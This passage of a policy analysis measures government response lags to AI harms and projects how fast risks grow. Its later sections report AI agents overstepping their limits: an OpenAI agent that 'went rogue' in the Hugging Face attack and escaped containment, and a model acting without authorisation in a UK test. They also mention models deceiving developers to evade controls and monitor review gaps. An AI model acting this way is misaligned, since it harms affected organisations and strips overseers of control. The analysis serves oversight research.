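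Voluntary rules are not always an alternative to binding ones. SB 53, for example, turned the kind of framework that companies had promised in Seoul into an enforceable duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as the point on which regulators are converging. The earlier promises may have made the law easier to write, since legislators could point out that companies had already agreed to the main requirement. But they may instead have delayed it by giving legislators a reason to wait, and the dates are consistent with either explanation.

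### What 480 incidents show about monitoring

Mumtaz and colleagues also used their 480 incidents, which date from 2020 to 2026, to measure whether the main rules work once an AI system is in use. They compared the incidents with the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary framework and EU data protection law. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the ongoing monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. People outside the company had detected 95% of the incidents.

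Companies could not have broken the Article 72 duty in any of the 480 cases, because it had not begun to apply to anyone when the paper appeared in May 2026. The 77.1% is therefore not a rate of lawbreaking, although the paper labels it "non-compliance". The sample also includes incidents outside the EU, and because of the postponement, the duty still has almost no practical effect.

The figure also depends on keywords in news reports. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention whether the software company kept performance logs. News stories are even less likely to mention a company's report of a serious incident, because companies send these reports to regulators, not to the press. Mumtaz and colleagues found no sign of such a report in 82.9% of the relevant incidents, but companies could have reported all of them without the news stories mentioning it.

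They also found that compliance was far more common in incidents detected by a company's own monitoring (87.5%) than in the others (5.3%). Most of this difference is probably built into the method, because how an incident came to light was one of the two things they used to decide whether a company had been monitoring. An incident that the company's own monitoring caught would therefore nearly always pass. The group detected this way is also small, at 24 incidents.

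The paper recommends binding duties with penalties, but its figures do not support its claim that these appear to outperform voluntary approaches. At face value, the voluntary NIST framework did best, with high alignment in 48.8% of incidents, mainly because withdrawing a product counts towards alignment, and companies often did this after a scandal. Data protection law was in force with large fines throughout the period, but 92.2% of the relevant incidents had too little public evidence to judge. The recommendation may still be right, but testing it requires data from a period when companies were subject to the duties.

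### Why the comparison is confounded

The fastest binding responses here concern cars, which differ from chatbots in more than the rules that govern them. A crash happens at a known time and place, usually with witnesses and police, and the vehicle has an owner and a number plate. Governments have licensed drivers and inspected cars for about a century, so California could add automated vehicles to an existing system. These features made it easy to write binding rules, and they also make it easy to see a harm and act on it.

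Liu's comparison of the rules for robots shows a similar pattern. Binding laws and technical standards mostly cover defined products and physical hazards, while voluntary frameworks cover how organisations manage risk in general. If governments respond faster to harms from physical products anyway, binding rules will look faster even if they don't speed up the response. Uber's suspension in Arizona suggests this, though it is a single case.

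The bias can also make binding rules look slow, because governments may write them for the problems that have already proved hardest to solve. The voluntary commitments mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened, so there is often no harm from which to measure a delay.

A fairer test would keep the type of harm the same and change only the rule. Comparing American states may not do this for products such as chatbots, because companies sell the same model across the country. A change to the federal crash-reporting order is more promising. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Researchers could check whether inquiries took longer to start after the change, although there have been few.

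The EU's postponement may offer a better test from December 2027. Recruitment systems that reach the market after that date will fall under the reporting duty, while older ones will not unless their design changes. Researchers could compare how quickly authorities act on similar harms from the two groups. Companies may distort the comparison by avoiding design changes to stay exempt. Authorities would also have to share the dates of confidential reports.

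## What the lags imply for risks that grow faster

A response lag matters more when the risk is growing quickly. If something doubles every *d* months, then during a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^(L/d)

Suppose a risk doubles every four months. American state attorneys general took 65 days to open their inquiry into Instagram, and in that time the risk would grow to about 1.45 times its starting size. It would reach about 23 times its starting size in 18 months and 64 times in 24 months, which is how long the European Commission took to get from opening its TikTok case to its preliminary finding on addictive design.

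A government that wants to act before the quantity doubles has *d* months, or four months in this example. Nearly all the responses that met this limit were inquiries, interim measures or rulings under existing laws. New York's first companion chatbot law, one of the quickest new statutes, took 198 days, long enough for the quantity to roughly triple. South Korea's parliament passed its 2024 deepfake law about a month after a scandal, but it was extending a ban from 2020.

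The formula doesn't work for very long lags, because exponential growth usually slows or stops well before they end. For the seven years and five months before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it would give growth of about five million times, and nothing about deepfakes is known to have grown that much.

### Where the four months come from

The figure comes mainly from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's time horizon as about four minutes.

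*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the best models' time horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223), and have doubled every 131 days, or a little over four months, since 2023 (107 to 161). The confidence interval for the more recent rate alone means that time horizons could grow anywhere from 11-fold to 35-fold over 18 months.

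The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could still make each horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential trend but found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

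Progress may have sped up since. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

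METR's estimate is for a score that combines many benchmarks, and such a score has no natural doubling time. If the time horizon sped up by the same factor, which is only an assumption, its doubling time would fall from 131 days to 69. The time horizon would then grow about 250-fold over 18 months, or about 58-fold with the 1.4 figure. Small changes in *d* greatly change the projected growth over long lags, so projections over 18 months or more are only illustrative.

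The doubling time may not be constant. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Capability runs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means surpassing human scientists in every field. With the paper's chosen settings, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If progress accelerated like this, a formula with a fixed *d* would understate growth late in a lag.

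Evidence also suggests that the measured trend exaggerates progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of the METR trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected.

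*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR to use, and staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The evidence for a four-month doubling time is therefore strongest for tasks whose results a computer can check. Some dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, may consist of such tasks, but others depend on judgement.

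### Capability growth is not harm growth

Harm depends not only on what a model can do but also on how many people use it, what they use it for, which safeguards the company adds and how well everyone else is protected. A model that can complete tasks 23 times as long therefore does not necessarily do 23 times as much harm. For example, automated vehicles improved for years while California's collision rate per mile fell gradually.

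Revenue is a rough guide to how quickly use is growing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and that in early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eight times. At these rates, revenue doubles in about seven, five and four months. But revenue also changes with prices, and most of what people pay for is harmless.

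Deepfakes offer a more direct measure of growth. Based on figures from Abraham and colleagues, the AI Incident Database recorded an average of 0.2 deepfake incidents a month in the period to June 2020 and 6.7 a month in 2023 and 2024. That is a doubling time of about 12 months, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. The rise was uneven, and part of it reflects greater press attention.

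The next table repeats the sum with slower doubling times: 196 days, from the longer METR series, and 12 months, from the deepfake counts.

| Lag | Example | *d* = 4 months | *d* = 196 days | *d* = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Indonesia's block on Grok | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 65 days | State inquiry into Instagram | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 198 days | New York's first companion chatbot law enacted | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
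| 18 months | Wait for most of the SAFE AI Act | 23 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 24 months | Commission's first finding on TikTok's design | 64 | 13 | 4 |

A problem's doubling time hardly matters if a government responds within a few weeks, but it matters a great deal if the response takes two years. In that time, a problem that doubles every year becomes four times as large, while one that doubles every four months becomes 64 times as large.

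### Responses to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The announcement was a warning about a capability, not a report of harm, so the figures that follow measure how quickly the American government reacted to a public warning and are not response lags in the strict sense.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). He signed it 33 to 62 days after the April announcement, depending on the announcement's exact date. At a four-month doubling time, that delay corresponds to growth of 1.2 to 1.4 times. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the order gave the government no power to approve or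 block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). It therefore counts as a voluntary response and does not end the lag to a formal one.

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the debate shifted markedly with the Mythos announcement, after officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. This account dates from July, when the outcome was already known, so hindsight may have influenced it. Still, the connection is plausible because the order focuses on models with strong cyber abilities.

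Congress also moved within weeks. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, later known as the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

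The response slowed after that. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 11 AI bills had passed committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 15 September, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that no Senate vote was in sight for bills on safety, a ban on superintelligence or an AI kill switch.

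### Responses to agents acting without authorisation

In the summer of 2026, AI agents began to cause incidents by acting outside the limits companies had set for them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of these incidents involving all the leading AI companies. Each began with a system that a company was running internally. The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July.

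*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported OpenAI's part in the incident on 22 July. A day later, the White House was "monitoring" the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). Monitoring creates no duty and opens no case, so it does not count as a formal response.

On 29 September the President signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The administration announced its voluntary accord with AI companies the same day. The vice president praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Within a week the President announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence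 (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). By 4 December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

| Federal act | Date in 2026 | Kind | Days from the Mythos announcement | Days from Hugging Face's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on review before release | 2 June | Voluntary | 33–62 | – |
| FRONTIER Act introduced | 23 July | Bill | 84–113 | 7 |
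| White House monitors the breach | 23 July | Statement | – | 7 |
| Accord with AI companies | 29 September | Voluntary | 152–181 | 75 |
| Super Intelligence Force reported | 4 October | New federal body | 157–186 | 80 |
| Deadline to hire auditors | 31 December | Depends on whether missing it brings a penalty | 245–274 | 168 |

The table leaves out private talks with companies, any federal steps before June, and everything that states and other countries did. California's attorney general, for example, has announced an investigation, which counts as a formal inquiry. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day lag is a coincidence, because its sponsors had published the draft six weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure.

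During a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in July, a model acted against a real software project without authorisation. The institute published its investigation in October. Measuring the lag from that publication would leave out up to three months in which officials could have known about the incident. The investigation would also not end the lag, because it was the institute's review of its own test rather than a regulator's inquiry.

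The 2026 cases cannot show whether the growth formula is right. At a four-month doubling time, the best models' horizons should have grown about fourfold between April and early December. But METR's original series ended with Claude Mythos in May, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so there is no later result on the same tasks to check this against.

### The bills pending in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main federal proposals on 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

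| Proposal | Stage on 4 December 2026 | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised version of the July bill | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Introduced that week | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

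The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider this proposal the strongest of the three, but they think time is its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most measures would start 18 months later.

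Even if the Act became law on 1 January 2027, which is very unlikely for a draft, most of it would not apply until July 2028, about 27 months after the Mythos announcement. Growth over that period would be about 108-fold with a doubling time of four months, 18-fold with 196 days and fivefold with 12 months.

The wait may be partly unavoidable, since a new regulator has to hire staff and write standards before it can test anything. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems because standards were missing and authorities were unprepared. A shorter deadline might be postponed for the same reasons.

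Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If their sponsors reintroduce them, a researcher who measures the delay from the new date will leave out the work done in 2026.

Hashim and colleagues also write that MONITOR's approval rule would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, federal practice has gone well beyond the voluntary review in the June order. When a practice develops without a published decision, the lag has no clear end date, so a dataset of laws and orders would miss the response.

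### Objections to projecting past lags forward

The harms in the earlier tables mostly came from finished products that anyone could use. Frontier risks may begin inside a company, where outsiders see little, which could slow governments' response. Growing political interest in AI could speed it up. New York took far less time to pass a law on chatbots than on feeds. The measured lags are a reasonable starting point for a projection, but they come from three kinds of harm and mostly leave out governments that did nothing.

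A severe event can greatly shorten the lag, as the second Boeing 737 MAX crash and the death in Uber's Arizona test did. But the officials who responded within days already had the power to act, and new rules can still take years after a disaster. Relying on a severe event to speed up the response also means accepting the harm it does.

Acting early can mean regulating the wrong thing. The June order dealt with reviewing models before release. Six weeks later the public learned of the Hugging Face attack. The main model in that attack was one OpenAI did not intend to release, so a review before release would probably not have covered it. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally, which suggests that its drafters had learned from the summer's incidents, or at least had the same problem in mind. A government that had passed a binding law in June might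 have had to amend it by August, which is a reason to prefer early rules that are easy to change, although waiting has drawbacks too.

The growth formula applies only when a late response still helps, and for some harms it doesn't. In the Hugging Face case, the agent activity that investigators examined ended on 13 July, three days before the disclosure. Even an order issued on the day of disclosure could not have prevented that activity, though it might have prevented a repeat. If a single event could do irreversible damage on a very large scale, no lag counted from the first harm would be short enough. Only rules already in force before the event would help, so the lag would have to be counted from the first credible warning.

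### Standing powers and interim measures

The measured cases give the most support to standing powers, which a regulator holds before a harm appears. In the robocall, ChatGPT and Cruise cases, authorities used such powers within 10 to 22 days. A risk that doubles every four months grows by only 13% in 22 days. This evidence is confounded in the same way as the comparison of binding and voluntary rules, and it leaves out authorities that had such powers but did not use them.

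Ofcom's Grok investigation shows that a regulator with the power to open a case can still be slow to finish it. A regulator also needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a proposed pre-release check would be binding only to the extent that the agency has the people and tools to keep up with every new model. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

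The blocks on Grok and Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT are also good evidence for interim measures, at least for their speed. But all of these worked by cutting users off from a product, and a block in one country would not stop agents running inside a company in another. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would be the nearest federal equivalent. They would start almost at once, so they might matter more in the first 18 months than the rest of the Act.

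### Mandatory reporting and preset triggers

Mandatory reporting could plausibly shorten the lag, but the measured cases do not show that it does. Regulators did not learn the most important facts about Cruise or Waymo through the federal crash-reporting order.

A reporting duty for frontier AI would have little existing practice to build on. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies' disclosures of how much research they have handed over to AI agents are voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own measures. They want a federal standards body to set common measures and have companies report against them. According to one of their figures, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by its own model rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. An annual report could have missed the whole change, so officials might want reports more often. The share cannot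 keep growing exponentially, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

A company can report only what somebody notices. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, of which people review about 50. What gets reported also depends on how the law defines an incident. Unlike state frontier laws, the June discussion draft did not require actual harm before an incident became reportable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it would catch more near misses. However, the draft left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls, which the state laws include.

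A preset trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that a specific measurement or event will lead to a specific action. In theory, it removes most of the time spent deciding. Abraham and colleagues pair each of their six phases with possible government measures, from early monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits, so a change of phase could serve as a trigger. But they want experts rather than a count to determine the phase, which would bring back some of the delay.

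None of the responses in the earlier tables was started by a preset trigger, so there is no measured evidence that triggers shorten the lag. The closest example of such a trigger is the EU's seven-day limit for national authorities to act on a serious incident, but it has had almost no practical effect yet.

A trigger can fail because people with much of the same data disagree about whether it has been met. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR, which had much of the same private data as the company, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A government trigger would need a measurement that both sides accept, and METR warned in the title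 of its November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Triggers tied to observable events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, would avoid some of that dispute, but they would be met only after the event had happened.
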